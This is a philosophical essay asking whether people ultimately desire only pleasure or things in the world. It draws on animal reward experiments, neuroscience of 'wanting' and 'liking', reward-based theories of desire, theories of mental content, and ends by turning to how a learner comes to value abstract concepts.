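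He claims that only pleasure and pain strengthen or weaken ultimate desires, and he thinks the strongest objection is to the word "only". Pleasure and pain plausibly do this, but other things might too, and he has no argument that they don't. He prefers the stronger claim mainly because it lets us agree both with Butler, who thought pleasure resulted from getting other things we want, and with Bentham, who thought pleasure governed us. That makes the claim attractive but isn't much evidence that it's true. The weaker claim, that pleasure is one of the things that sustain desires, is easier to believe and is enough to distinguish a desire's cause from its object.

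### The reward event

The philosopher Carolyn Morillo defended an opposing view in "The Reward Event and Motivation" (1990) and in her book *Contingent Creatures* (1995). Roughly, she holds that people desire only an event in the brain's reward system for its own sake, and that they want food, friends and freedom because these lead to that event.

The view that people ultimately want only the reward signal is understandable, because the brain's reward system has a large role in what animals learn to pursue and what they choose. If all learning and choice depended on that signal, it might seem arbitrary to say that people ultimately want anything else.

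But the reward event's role in learning a desire doesn't make that event the object of the desire. Suppose a newspaper keeps only the columnists who attract readers. Its gardening columnist still has her job only because she attracts readers, but she writes about roses. Similarly, a desire might survive in Marta only because it has led to many reward events, and still be a desire to be free. She may also desire the reward event, just as the columnist may also care about attracting readers, but that is a separate question.

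The reward event's role in choice doesn't establish Morillo's conclusion either. If the thought of crossing the border sets off a reward event in Marta, which then moves her to go, she has what Moore called a pleasant thought, and that thought may be about the border rather than about pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) notes that pleasure generally seems to motivate us toward ends that are pleasant to envision, rather than toward the pleasure itself.

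Morillo could still be right that human desires are always about the reward event. But showing this would take evidence about how people choose when they can have the event without its usual causes, or the causes without the event. The event's importance in learning and choice isn't enough, because we would expect it on either view.

### Sugar water and sickness

On holiday in Sicily, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson ate his first watermelon at a market in Palermo and found it delicious. That evening he drank too much red wine and was horribly sick. A couple of days later, he was thirsty and went back to the market for more. The sight of the slices made him feel sick for a moment, but he remembered how good the last one had been and bought some anyway. It tasted disgusting, and he has never knowingly eaten watermelon since.

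Dickinson and Balleine (2010), in *Pleasures of the Brain*, describe reproducing this episode with rats. In a single session, they taught thirsty rats to press a lever for sugar water, which was new to the rats. Immediately afterwards, they injected the rats with a mild toxin that upset their stomachs. When the rats next had access to the lever, it delivered nothing, so they could go only by the value they already placed on sugar water. They pressed as readily as if they had never been ill. Once they could earn and taste sugar water again, they stopped pressing.

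Another group had the same training and the same illness, but also tasted the sugar water again in a separate cage before the test. These rats did not go on to press the lever. This is important because it suggests that the rats weren't pressing out of habit. Nothing unpleasant had ever happened to them at the lever, so if they had merely acquired a habit of pressing it, a bad experience in another cage would have made no difference. (With enough practice, rats do form habits like this, and will go on pressing for a food that has lost its value.)

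The outcome also depended on how the second taste felt. Rats that tasted the sugar water again on ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, later pressed the lever more readily than rats that tasted it again without the drug. But ondansetron had no effect when given during the lever test itself. In another experiment, rats that ate a food after a dose of midazolam, which seems to make food more pleasant, later pressed more for that food.

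Dickinson and Balleine propose the hedonic interface theory to explain these results. They think an animal has two systems for controlling its behaviour. A reflex system responds directly to bodily conditions such as thirst and poisoning. A cognitive system plans, using beliefs about what each action leads to and a stored value for each result. The reflex system can't change these values by itself, but conscious feeling connects the two systems. When a rat feels sick while tasting sugar water, the stored value of sugar water drops. After that, the stored value can guide the rat's choices without any feeling. Dickinson likewise avoids watermelon because of the value he has stored for it, though he doesn't know whether he would still find it disgusting.

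The claim about consciousness is the least secure part of this theory. Dickinson and Balleine accept that evolution could have used an unfelt signal instead, much as a factory sensor converts pressure into numbers for a computer. A rat's lever presses can't show whether its signal is felt or unfelt.

On the hedonic interface theory, pleasure and nausea set the value of a goal, but the goal itself is the sugar water. This is close to reinforcement hedonism, and Garson takes it as support for his view. But he concedes that an inferential hedonist could explain the same results. Perhaps the rats only ever wanted pleasure, believed that sugar water would provide it, and corrected this belief when they tasted it again. The experiments don't rule this out, but they do count against the view that what an animal feels while choosing must drive its choice, since blocking nausea at that moment made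 no difference.

### The salt lever

Dickinson's rats had to taste the sugar water again before they stopped working for it. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports a case in which something became attractive without any new experience of that kind.

Researchers fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall with its own sound, the rat received a salt solution about three times as salty as seawater, which rats find disgusting. Another lever predicted sugar, and a control lever predicted nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

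After at least 50 of these pairings, the experimenters gave the rats injections that mimic the effects of a severe lack of sodium, which the rats had never experienced. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without delivering any salt. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before, and they still ignored the control lever. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

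To describe this, Robinson and Berridge use a model in which the attraction of a cue depends on the animal's bodily state at the moment the cue appears:

$$\tilde{V}(s_t) = (r_t + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the value the animal has learned to associate with the cue, $\kappa$ represents its current state, and the last term is the discounted value of what comes later. If the state is the same as during training, then $\kappa = 1$ and $\log \kappa = 0$, so the cue keeps its learned value. As an example with made-up numbers and without the last term, suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and the lack of sodium raises $\log \kappa$ to 5. The lever's value is then +3, even though every taste of that solution has been disgusting.

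So an animal's attraction to something need not come from remembered pleasure. I don't think this refutes reinforcement hedonism. Over 80% of the rats made "liking" movements, such as sticking out their tongues, toward the end of the lever's appearances, so they may have been enjoying the prospect of salt, somewhat as the monk enjoys his daydreams. Also, reinforcement hedonism is about why ultimate desires last, whereas this experiment is about how an attraction starts.

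It also isn't obvious that nibbling a lever shows a desire for salt. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that in earlier studies, rats short of sodium did not work for salt until they had tasted it in that condition. They suggest that the lever-nibbling rats differed because they had a distinctive cue to react to. Similar evidence comes from rats with the same deficiency that, according to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, sought out and drank sour or bitter liquids that had once come mixed with salt, before they had tasted salt again.

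Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that no other food is known to act as either a punishment or a reward depending on what the body needs. Smaller changes are common, and *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the example of warmth, which is more rewarding when we are cold. But the rats presumably inherited the mechanism that makes salt attractive when they lack sodium, and Marta presumably inherited no mechanism that makes open borders attractive when she has too little freedom.

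### "Wanting" and "liking"

Berridge and his colleagues put "wanting" in quotation marks because they mean something narrower than desire. "Wanting" is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on an animal, and "liking" is the pleasure reaction to the reward itself. They measure "liking" in rats by facial movements, such as tongue protrusions, that human infants also make. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Terry Robinson report that "wanting" depends on large and robust brain systems that include dopamine, while "liking" depends on smaller, more fragile systems and doesn't require dopamine. In their 1998 review, *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, they had already concluded that dopamine produces neither the pleasure of a reward nor the learning that follows it.

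An unpublished philosophy draft, *Liking versus Wanting*, summarises how liking and wanting can be changed separately in animals. If researchers stimulate one part of the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, an animal shows more pleasure in its food but doesn't eat more of it. If they stimulate a different part, the animal eats more vigorously and works harder for food without showing any more pleasure.

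This makes Morillo's view harder to state. If the event that pleases an animal isn't the event that drives it to pursue things, she has to say which one is the reward event. If she picks "liking", she has to explain why animals seem to pursue some things without it. If she picks "wanting", her view implies that what people ultimately want is to be drawn toward things, which is an odd thing to want.

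Experiments with brain stimulation in people give little support to the view that we only ever want the signal. Decades ago, researchers gave a few patients a button that sent brief electrical pulses to sites near the striatum. The patients pressed it almost continually, sometimes to the exclusion of everything else, and many people concluded that the electrodes had reached the brain's pleasure centre. But *Liking versus Wanting* reports that the patients showed little sign of enjoyment and didn't say they felt pleasure. They mostly felt an urge to press the button again. Even if a patient did come to want the stimulation for its own sake, this would show only that people *can* want such a thing, not that they never want anything else.

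The draft also discusses late-stage addicts, who may feel a powerful urge to take a drug they don't expect to enjoy and see nothing good in. The urge is more than a habit, because an addict may plan elaborately to get the drug, and one who can't inject it will readily snort it. Dickinson and Balleine, however, think that "wanting" in general controls habits triggered by cues rather than the pursuit of goals.

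If people can pursue a drug without expecting any pleasure from it, that is a serious problem for inferential hedonism. Garson rejects inferential hedonism, but he doesn't think that anyone has shown this. Some patients with Parkinson's disease compulsively take more of their medication, L-DOPA, although they don't greatly enjoy it and may know that they don't. But they may still expect some pleasure from it. Garson reports, citing a personal communication from Berridge, that there seems to be no well-documented case of a person who strongly desires something and believes that getting it will bring no pleasure at all.

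Even an addict who expects no pleasure from a drug might not refute hedonism, because an unsatisfied urge is unpleasant and the addict might take the drug for relief. The human evidence does show that people want some things far more than they enjoy them. This is a problem for a hedonist who thinks people are good at judging what will please them, but one who thinks they are often mistaken can accept it.

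### Parents who care

In *Unto Others* (1998), Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson tried a different way of determining what at least some desires are about. They start from the observation that natural selection led parents to typically care for their children. It could have done this by giving parents an ultimate desire that their children do well, or by giving them an ultimate desire only for their own pleasure and making it pleasant to look after children.

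Garson presents their argument as a comparison of altruistic and hedonistic designs on three points. Both designs would have been available to our ancestors, because both need only a mind with beliefs and desires. They would also use about the same energy, since representing a child's welfare is no more work than representing one's own pleasure. But the altruistic design would be more reliable, because a hedonistic parent helps only if she believes that helping will please her or at least spare her some distress, and she might lack that belief.

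Suppose an altruistic parent and a hedonistic parent each notice 95 out of every 100 occasions when their child needs help. The altruist helps on all 95. The hedonist helps only when she expects helping to make her feel better. If she expects this on 98% of the occasions she notices, she helps on about 93. Over enough generations, this difference could matter a great deal.

Stich, in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2007), finds none of Sober and Wilson's evolutionary arguments convincing, though he thinks this one is their most powerful. He replies that evolution doesn't always produce the best design and, more interestingly, that a hedonistic parent's belief need not be fragile. She may be so deeply convinced that caring for her child will please her that no evidence could change her mind, not even three sleepless nights with a screaming baby. Such a parent would be just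 as dependable as an altruist.

Garson answers that this reduces the difference in reliability but doesn't eliminate it. The hedonistic parent still needs an ultimate desire for pleasure, an entrenched belief and an instrumental desire for the child's welfare, whereas the altruist needs only an ultimate desire for the child's welfare. The hedonistic parent's motivation can therefore fail in more ways. For example, a mutation might prevent the belief from developing.

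I'm not sure that counting parts favours the altruist. A desire for one's own pleasure is presumably useful for much besides raising children, so the hedonistic design might reuse an existing desire and add one entrenched belief. The altruistic design would add one new ultimate desire, which a mutation could also prevent from developing. It isn't clear which addition is more likely to fail. *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, a later reassessment of the debate, also treats Stich's challenges as serious enough that the case needs rethinking.

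But Stich's reply means the hedonist must give up the suggestion that we could see the parent's selfishness in what she does. We normally identify an instrumental desire by asking whether it would go away if the person's beliefs changed, as the brother's wish for penicillin would. If no evidence could change the parent's belief, we can't run this test on her, and she will act for her child whenever an altruist would. The hedonist can still insist that her desire is instrumental because of how her mind is organised, and that may be true.

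Sober and Wilson's argument doesn't carry over easily to reinforcement hedonism. Garson points out that altruism and inferential hedonism differ only in what the desires are about, which is why it was reasonable to assume that they use the same amount of energy. Reinforcement hedonism and its rivals differ in the mechanisms that maintain desires, and nobody knows which uses less energy. But reinforcement hedonism faces a similar worry about reliability. A parent with severe depression may get no pleasure for months from her baby or from imagining its future, yet go on wanting it to live. A reinforcement hedonist would have to say that the desire is fading slowly, or that avoiding some worse feeling sustains it. Neither seems impossible, but I find it more natural to suppose that something besides pleasure and pain maintains a desire like this.

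### If pleasure keeps values alive

Suppose that reinforcement hedonism is true and that Marta ultimately desires to be free. Whether she values freedom then depends on signals that have nothing to do with whether freedom is worth having. If travel came to make her lonely and anxious, and even the thought of an open border stopped pleasing her, she would eventually stop caring whether she could cross it. A government could make her stop caring without persuading her of anything, by attaching so many forms and queues to every journey that she came to dread travelling.

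Losing the desire in this way wouldn't show that it had been a desire for pleasure. A man may fall out of love with his wife because they no longer enjoy each other's company, but that doesn't mean he only ever loved the enjoyment. If Marta foresaw the change, what she ultimately wants would affect whether she tried to prevent it. Suppose somebody offered to replace her love of freedom with an equally enjoyable love of obedience. She would have no objection if she ultimately wanted only pleasure, but if she wanted to be free, she would have a good reason to refuse, because afterwards she wouldn't bother to stay free.

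Reinforcement hedonism doesn't settle which of these Marta is, because the pleasure she felt at the border could have strengthened several different desires. On those trips she was free, she believed she was free, and there was usually an open gate in front of her. The pleasure could have reinforced a desire for any of the three, or the secondary desire Hume described, for the pleasure itself. If she desires freedom and not open gates, something other than the pleasure has to explain why.

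## What makes a desire about the distant thing and not the nearby sign

Marta's pleasure at the border came at the end of a series of causes. The guards had no orders to stop anyone, so the gate stood open and the guard on duty looked bored. Light from the gate and the guard reached her eyes, she concluded that nobody would stop her, and she felt a pleasant lightness. We can know these causes and still not know which of them she desires.

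Philosophers call this the distality problem because the candidates for what a mental state is about lie at different distances from the mind. They have mostly discussed it for perception, using a frog as the standard example.

### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps at passing flies. It will also snap at a lead pellet flicked past it, because certain cells in its visual system respond to almost anything small, dark and moving. When these cells fire, the frog seems to represent something, which could be a fly, food, a small dark moving thing, or a dark patch crossing the frog's retina.

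Saying that a state represents whatever causes it doesn't settle whether a frog's cells represent the fly or the patch on the retina, since both cause the cells to fire. A pellet sometimes causes them to fire too, so on this view a frog that snaps at a pellet wouldn't be making a mistake.

Strictly, the distality problem is about distance, such as whether the frog represents something in the air or something on its retina. A related problem is whether the frog represents the thing in the air as food or as something small and dark. Both descriptions fit the same object in the same place, but snapping at a pellet is a mistake only if the frog represents food.

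Marta's desire raises both problems. It could be for the lightness, the sight of the gate or the absence of orders, which lie at different distances from her mind. But the absence of orders also means that she is safe from arrest and can visit a sister abroad, so even if her desire is for something at that distance, it could be for any of the three.

### The link that stays the same

In the 1980s, Fred Dretske proposed that a perception represents the cause that stays constant while the nearer causes vary. A white page looks white at noon and at dusk, although the light reaching the eye is very different. The perception is therefore a better guide to the page than to the light, so Dretske concluded that it represents the page.

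One could object that the perception represents a long list of alternatives, such as this pattern of light *or* that one *or* another. Dretske considered a creature that can detect a poison in several ways and can learn new ones, such as by a new smell. Its list of signs is therefore not fixed, and the only thing that all the signs, present and future, have in common is the poison.

This works well for the signs of Marta's freedom. She can learn from an open gate, a newspaper or a friend who crossed yesterday that nobody will stop her, and if she travels by sea there is no gate. Her desire responds to all of these signs and would respond to others she hasn't yet met. The frog is less flexible. If it snaps only in response to the same sort of dark patch on its retina, constancy gives us no reason to think the snap is about anything more distant than the patch.

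But Marta's feeling of lightness is as constant as her freedom, because she gets it whether she reads the newspaper or sees the gate. Constancy therefore rules out the newspaper and the gate as the object of her desire, but it doesn't settle whether she wants freedom or the feeling. This hardly matters for perception, because nobody thinks that seeing a page is about the feelings it produces. It matters for desire because hedonists believe that what we desire is the feeling we get when a desire is satisfied.

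### What the state is for

Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander start from biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why natural selection preserved hearts, so pumping is their function.

For Millikan, what a state represents depends on how the rest of the animal uses it. The frog's visual signal makes its tongue shoot out, which has helped frogs survive only when there was food in front of them, so the signal represents food. For Neander, it depends on what the visual system has the function of responding to. The system's cells can't detect whether something is nutritious, so on her view the signal represents a small, dark, moving thing. It represents the thing in the air rather than the patch on the retina because the system responds to the patch as a means of responding to the thing, and not the other way round. She offers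 this as a theory of perception and wouldn't apply it directly to a concept such as freedom.

Papineau applies the idea to desires. A desire is satisfied by the result it has the function of bringing about. Natural selection probably didn't give Marta a desire for open borders, but if reinforcement hedonism is true, pleasure has preserved her desire in a similar way. The desire's function might therefore seem to be to produce pleasure.

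This reasoning would imply that hearts and kidneys have the same function, because pumping blood and filtering it both helped our ancestors to leave offspring. But we distinguish the organs' functions by their particular contributions. Likewise, if every lasting desire has led to pleasure, then pleasure can't be what distinguishes Marta's desire for freedom from her desire for tea. A hedonist could deny that these are separate ultimate desires, but he would be assuming what he set out to prove.

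So an appeal to function counts fairly clearly against the view that the desire is about the lightness. It is less decisive when results usually occur together. If each trip left Marta unhindered, reunited her with her sister and annoyed her old government, all three may help to explain why the desire lasted. We would need to know whether she kept wanting to travel when one of them was missing.

### Desire as a way of learning

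Timothy Schroeder developed a theory of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and defended it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). According to Haas's summary in *Reinforcement learning*, to desire that P for its own sake is to use one's capacity to represent that P, in perception or thought, to make P a reward. P can be any condition, such as that nobody will stop Marta. Something is a reward, in the technical sense used here, if it triggers a particular kind of learning.

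Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains how the learning works. The brain's reward system takes in representations of the surroundings and keeps a stored value for each kind of thing it has encountered. It continually computes two amounts, the reward the animal is receiving now and the reward it expects next. It then compares what arrives with what it had predicted:

$$\delta = R_{\text{received}} - R_{\text{expected}}$$

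If Marta's reward system predicted 2 units and she receives 5, then $\delta = 3$. A positive $\delta$ raises the stored value and makes her more likely to repeat what she did. A negative $\delta$ does the opposite.

Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. His partner moves toward him, he steps back in time, and she smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he desired the smile, or more plausibly the approval it expressed. He has this desire even when no one is smiling at him, and even when he is asleep. Schroeder compares a desire to a light bulb connected to a switch. The representation is the switch, the learning signal is the light, and the desire is the bulb, which is there whether or not it is lit.

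Under the reward theory, not every tendency to act is a desire. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. If desires were just tendencies to act, this man would desire that radios be on. The reward theory allows that he doesn't, because turning on a radio may trigger no learning in him.

This answers Morillo's claim that people desire only the reward event. If Marta's reward system responds to the thought that nobody will stop her, then she desires that nobody stop her. That thought produces the signal but isn't about the signal. To desire the signal, Marta would need to be able to represent it, and that representation would have to drive her learning. A neuroscientist could perhaps come to desire the signal, but people wanted things long before anyone knew that reward signals existed.

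The theory is less helpful about the rest of the chain. Marta desires open gates if her reward system responds to a representation of open gates, and freedom if it responds to a representation of freedom. Her brain would be organised differently in each case, so in principle we could find out which she desires. But we would first need to know what each representation is about, which is the problem Dretske and Millikan were trying to solve.

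Schroeder also takes some desires to be ultimately for conditions inside the body. He treats the desire for food as instrumental, serving standing, unconscious desires to keep blood sugar and similar quantities at certain levels. A hungry child who reaches for a bread roll would then not want to eat it for its own sake. This isn't hedonism, but it's hard to believe that the child wants the roll only as a means to those bodily conditions.

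The neuroscience is also somewhat uncertain. Schroeder identifies the reward system with a dopamine circuit in the middle of the brain, but Berridge, among others, disputes that this circuit computes reward. Pober acknowledges the dispute but thinks it doesn't undermine the general model of prediction and error.

Haas objects instead that the theory covers only what people want for its own sake. Drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself, while grinding the beans is valuable only because it leads to coffee, yet people want to do both. She therefore proposes that to desire something is to assign it either reward or expected value, consciously or not. This definition includes instrumental desires, so finding that an agent desires freedom doesn't by itself show whether the agent wants freedom for its own sake or for what it leads to.

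She also discusses what the neuroscientists Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward. Unlike someone playing a video game, an animal that eats an apple isn't awarded points from outside. It has only the taste, and has to assign the value itself. Evolution may have supplied mechanisms that turn certain sensations into reward. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that in people, reward may instead be a by-product of the brain measuring how close someone is to a goal she has adopted, such as getting married. If Marta's desire works like this, the lightness depends on her already having freedom as a goal, much as Butler thought the pleasure of eating depends on an appetite for food.

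### Frogs' legs and a Milky Way

Pober agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system. They identify desires with the part of the system that registers received reward, but he thinks the right part is the one that registers expected reward. He uses two examples to motivate this change.

Marge has never eaten frogs' legs, and the thought of them disgusts her. She tries one to avoid upsetting her host and loves it. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one as an adult and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet.

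| | Expected reward | Received reward | Desired it beforehand, on the original theory | Desired it beforehand, on the revised theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marge and the frogs' legs | None | High | Yes | No |
| Homer and the Milky Way | High | None | No | Yes |

The revised theory seems to get both Marge's and Homer's cases right. Defenders of the original theory could say that Marge had always desired things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frogs' legs do. They could also say that Homer desired a certain taste experience and wrongly believed that the chocolate bar would provide it. But this defence makes the experience, rather than the bar, the object of Homer's desire. If freedom came to disappoint Marta, the same reasoning would suggest that she had never desired freedom, only something it used to give her. The revised theory allows her to desire freedom and still be disappointed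 by it.

Pober's main argument is about timing. A desire makes someone act before she has the thing she wants, but the reward system registers received reward only once she has it. Expected reward changes as soon as she sees that the thing is within reach, which is early enough to make her act. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that past rewards determine her current expected reward, and so still influence action indirectly. But it seems more natural to identify the desire with the state that moves her directly.

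They had considered this option and rejected it, because a prediction can be true or false and a desire can't. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, for example that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. If it turns out cloudy, someone who believed it would be sunny should give up the belief. If she wanted it to be sunny and had a weather machine, her desire would give her a reason to change the weather. Belief and desire differ in what she should do when their content doesn't match the world, so the content of a desire can be a prediction.

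An experiment by Schultz and colleagues (1992) shows how the revised theory separates a sign from the thing it indicates. Monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials, their reward systems produced a learning signal when the juice arrived. Once they had learned the task, the signal came when the light blinked, and the juice no longer produced one because the monkeys expected it. If a desire were for whatever sets off the signal, the trained monkeys would have wanted the light rather than the juice.

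Pober avoids this by defining a desire for something as a standing readiness to respond to signs of it. The monkeys desired juice because their reward systems responded to things that predicted juice. Similarly, Marta's reward system responds to the open gate, but she desires whatever the gate predicts.

Pober defines the desired thing as what is rewarding without depending on any learned association. This is hard to identify even for the monkeys, because the early signals came when they received the juice, before they drank it. Pober suggests that receiving juice was already a sign of drinking it. But drinking might in turn be a sign of something else, such as a taste or a change in the blood. Freedom probably isn't rewarding to anyone without a good deal of learning, so by this definition it might be only a sign, and the lightness might be the thing desired. Pober allows that people can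 come to desire a learned sign for its own sake, but we can't tell from his definition when this has happened.

The choice between the theories also affects how we judge addicts. Drugs seem to make the brain expect more reward than they deliver. On the original theory, the extra pull this creates isn't part of the addict's desire, and Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that she is less to blame for acting on it. On Pober's theory, the extra pull is part of the desire, so this excuse fails, though there may be others. Neither theory makes the reward signal what the addict desires.

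### Choosing by pleasure

Unlike Arpaly, Schroeder and Pober, who define desire without mentioning pleasure, Peter Carruthers puts pleasure at the centre of his account. In *Human Motives* (2024), he draws on recent science to construct a form of hedonism that he thinks escapes all the earlier objections. In this view, people decide by imagining each alternative and responding to it with feeling.

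According to Carruthers's *Pleasure and Desire*, when Marta imagines crossing the border, networks in her brain that assign value respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of her representation of the crossing. She does the same for staying at home, and usually picks whichever is more pleasant to represent. This lets people compare things that have little else in common, such as the taste of honey and the pain of bee stings. On this account, a desire is a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it.

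The account doesn't cover everything we call a desire. *Pleasure and (Affective Forms of) Desire* (Carruthers, 2025) distinguishes this emotional kind of desire from goals and intentions. The parent with severe depression might keep the goal of looking after her baby without the emotional desire to do so.

According to *Human Motives*, if pleasure decides every choice, whether everyone always acts for pleasure depends on what pleasure is. Some philosophers, including Morillo, think it is an intrinsic quality of experience that attracts us by its feel, and that view leads to hedonism. But pleasure might instead represent its object as good, much as vision represents a strawberry as red. *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"* (2024), a short piece about the book, says that someone who saves a life would then do it because saving the life seems valuable to her in itself. Her anticipated pleasure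 is just its seeming that way to her. The same account leaves room for acting from duty.

Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, argues that pleasure represents value. "Valence" is the pleasant or unpleasant aspect of a mental state. Some things, such as food when we are hungry and other people's admiration, please us because they promoted our ancestors' survival and reproduction. Others please us because we have learned to associate them with these. Pleasure therefore carries information about what is good for us in evolutionary terms, which explains its role in choice and learning. Theories of content like Dretske's and Millikan's then imply that pleasure represents this "adaptive value". People don't think of it as adaptive value, just as someone can see that one flock is larger than another without thinking about numbers.

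Moore distinguished a pleasant thought from the thought of a pleasure. His distinction casts doubt on the claim that hedonism follows if pleasure is only a feeling. Even if the thought of crossing moves Marta only because of how it feels, it doesn't follow that she crosses for the sake of that feeling or any later one.

The representational theory of pleasure doesn't rule out hedonism. People can represent their own future pleasures as good, so a hedonist could accept that pleasure represents value and still insist that only our own pleasures ever strike us as good in themselves. Carruthers thinks altruism is both possible and frequent, but showing that it is frequent requires evidence about what strikes people as good, which a theory of pleasure can't provide.

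Defining value as adaptive value also has the odd consequence that many of the noblest acts depend on a sort of illusion. When someone dies to save a stranger, the act usually doesn't help spread her genes, so the pleasure or approval that moved her misrepresented its value. That doesn't make her selfish, since people can act for someone else's sake even when their evaluation is mistaken.

*The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* raises a related problem for Jesse Prinz's theory of emotion. Prinz compares an emotion to the beep of a device that warns drivers about police radar. The beep represents radar because radar reliably causes it, but any other noise would have worked as well. The paper contends that feelings aren't arbitrary in this way. If some creature felt disgust whenever it met something beautiful, it would be strange to say that its disgust presented things as beautiful.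 Carruthers also derives the content of pleasure from the information it carries, so he too needs to explain why a pleasant option seems *good* to Marta. He could point out that pleasure leads people to choose things and to judge them good, but a critic could reply that a feeling can occur without its usual effects on behaviour.

### The apple or the experience

Other philosophers think pleasure is a command. On Barlassina and Hayward's view, a pleasant experience has the content "more of me!", where "me" is the experience itself. Carruthers agrees that if they were right, and if all decisions depended on pleasure, people would always be trying to get experiences for themselves.

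One of his arguments against commands is that people stare at gruesome accidents, although the sight is very unpleasant. If the unpleasantness were a command to have less of the experience, they should look away, whereas an evaluation of the accident as bad would make it worth attending to. A defender of commands could answer that curiosity produces a competing command. He also argues that pleasure and displeasure mainly involve brain regions that evaluate outcomes, not the ones that plan actions, where he would expect to find commands.

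In *The informational profile of valence*, Martínez and Barlassina reply with two rules of thumb for distinguishing descriptions from commands. A state is probably a description if it carries more information about the world than about what the person will do, and probably a command if the reverse is true. Seeing a tree reveals little about a person's next action, while an instruction to the muscles reveals a lot. A state is also more likely to be a command if it comes late in the process that leads from the senses to behaviour. They argue that pleasure is a command by both rules.

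It isn't obvious that pleasure at the thought of something predicts whether a person will pursue it. On Carruthers's account, the brain combines pleasure with the likelihood of success and the effort required before a person forms an intention. We therefore can't infer from someone's pleasure at the thought of honey whether he will risk being stung to get it. Martínez and Barlassina regard their own rules as fallible.

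Hedonism depends less on this dispute than it seems to. Martínez has defended a version in which the command is about something in the world, and one could equally hold that pleasure evaluates the experience. So there are four possible views of what the pleasure of eating an apple conveys:

| | About the apple | About the experience |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | "This apple is good" | "This experience is good" |
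| Command | "Get more of this apple!" | "Get more of this experience!" |

Carruthers defends the top-left view and treats the bottom-right view as its only serious rival. But both views in the left-hand column allow that we can want something other than our own experience, and both in the right-hand column cast doubt on this. The important question is therefore whether pleasure is about the apple or the experience, and showing that pleasure represents value doesn't answer it. Carruthers rejects the bottom-left view on the grounds that emotions produce urges to act separately from their pleasantness or unpleasantness. If he is wrong about this, his theory of pleasure fails, but he can keep his case for altruism.

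His best support for the left-hand column is that the brain's evaluations respond to what an experience represents. Someone who meets a bear fears the bear, and the evaluation that produces the fear depends on the bear's approach. Imagining a bear works the same way. If Marta's pleasure in imagining the crossing also responds to what she imagines, it need not be about her own experience.

What Marta imagines probably includes an open gate, nobody stopping her and the lightness she expects to feel, and her pleasure could be a response to any of these. Carruthers notes that people can often separate the good features of a thing from the bad by shifting their attention between them, and Marta could try something similar. If her pleasure disappears when she imagines the same gate with a guard who has orders to arrest her on the way back, it wasn't a response to the gate. To find that it was a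 response to her freedom, she would also have to be able to represent freedom separately from the gates, guards and feelings that usually come with it, and she can't perceive freedom directly.

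## How a learner comes to value something it cannot sense

Marta cannot sense her freedom directly and has to infer it from what she sees and feels. She was making this inference when the reward arrived, so the reward could have made her value being free as well as the sights and feelings she inferred it from.

### From a reward to a valued concept

The process has four steps:

1. The learner builds a world model. When several things it senses keep occurring together, it adds a hidden variable that would explain them.
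2. A reward arrives while the learner is perceiving or thinking about something.
3. The brain gives credit for the reward to whatever was active in the model at that moment, which may include hidden variables, and raises the value it has stored for them.
4. Later, the learner considers a plan. If its model predicts that a valued hidden variable will hold, the plan seems attractive, even if it involves none of the original sights and sounds.

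As a child, Marta noticed that permits, locked gates and nervous adults went together, and she formed the concept of not being allowed to leave. On her first trip without a permit, it occurred to her that she could go wherever she liked, and she had a very pleasant afternoon. Years later, someone offers her a job in a country she can't picture. The thought that she could leave whenever she wanted helps make the offer appealing.

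Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, proposes that human values in general are concepts that abstract over situations in which we have received rewards, and that we come to value these concepts for their own sake. He cites a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari video games. In Space Invaders, it represented screens with similar value as similar even when they looked different, and it kept apart screens that looked alike but differed in value. Something comparable may happen in people. Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, scanned volunteers' brains while they learned rules about simple visual features, and found that high-value abstract representations increasingly guided their choices.

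Marta uses her concept of freedom to predict whether the guard will reach for his radio and whether her cousin will get a visa. If those predictions kept failing, she would have to revise the concept, however pleasant her trips were. So even if rewards help determine which concepts a learner forms, "freedom" is not only her label for whatever has pleased her.

A more serious objection is that Marta may want freedom only as a means to reward. In the theory of reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is an estimate of the rewards that will follow it, so the value stored for freedom may just be her belief that freedom leads to reward. But a stored value can begin as a record of past rewards without being a belief about future ones. A person who reads that cocaine causes intense pleasure may be sure it would do so for her and still feel no pull toward it. Dickinson's rats likewise went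 on working for sugar water until they had tasted it again. These cases don't show that Marta values freedom for its own sake, since a brain could also store a value for medicine, which is wanted only as a means.

### Only concepts can be liked

In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a possible design for artificial general intelligence that he thinks resembles the human brain. One part calculates rewards from whatever inputs it has, such as signals of pain or tasty food. Another part, the value function, assigns values to plans and ideas, and its only inputs are the learned concepts in the world model. Byrnes's view is almost the reverse of the access argument, according to which an agent can value only its own percepts.

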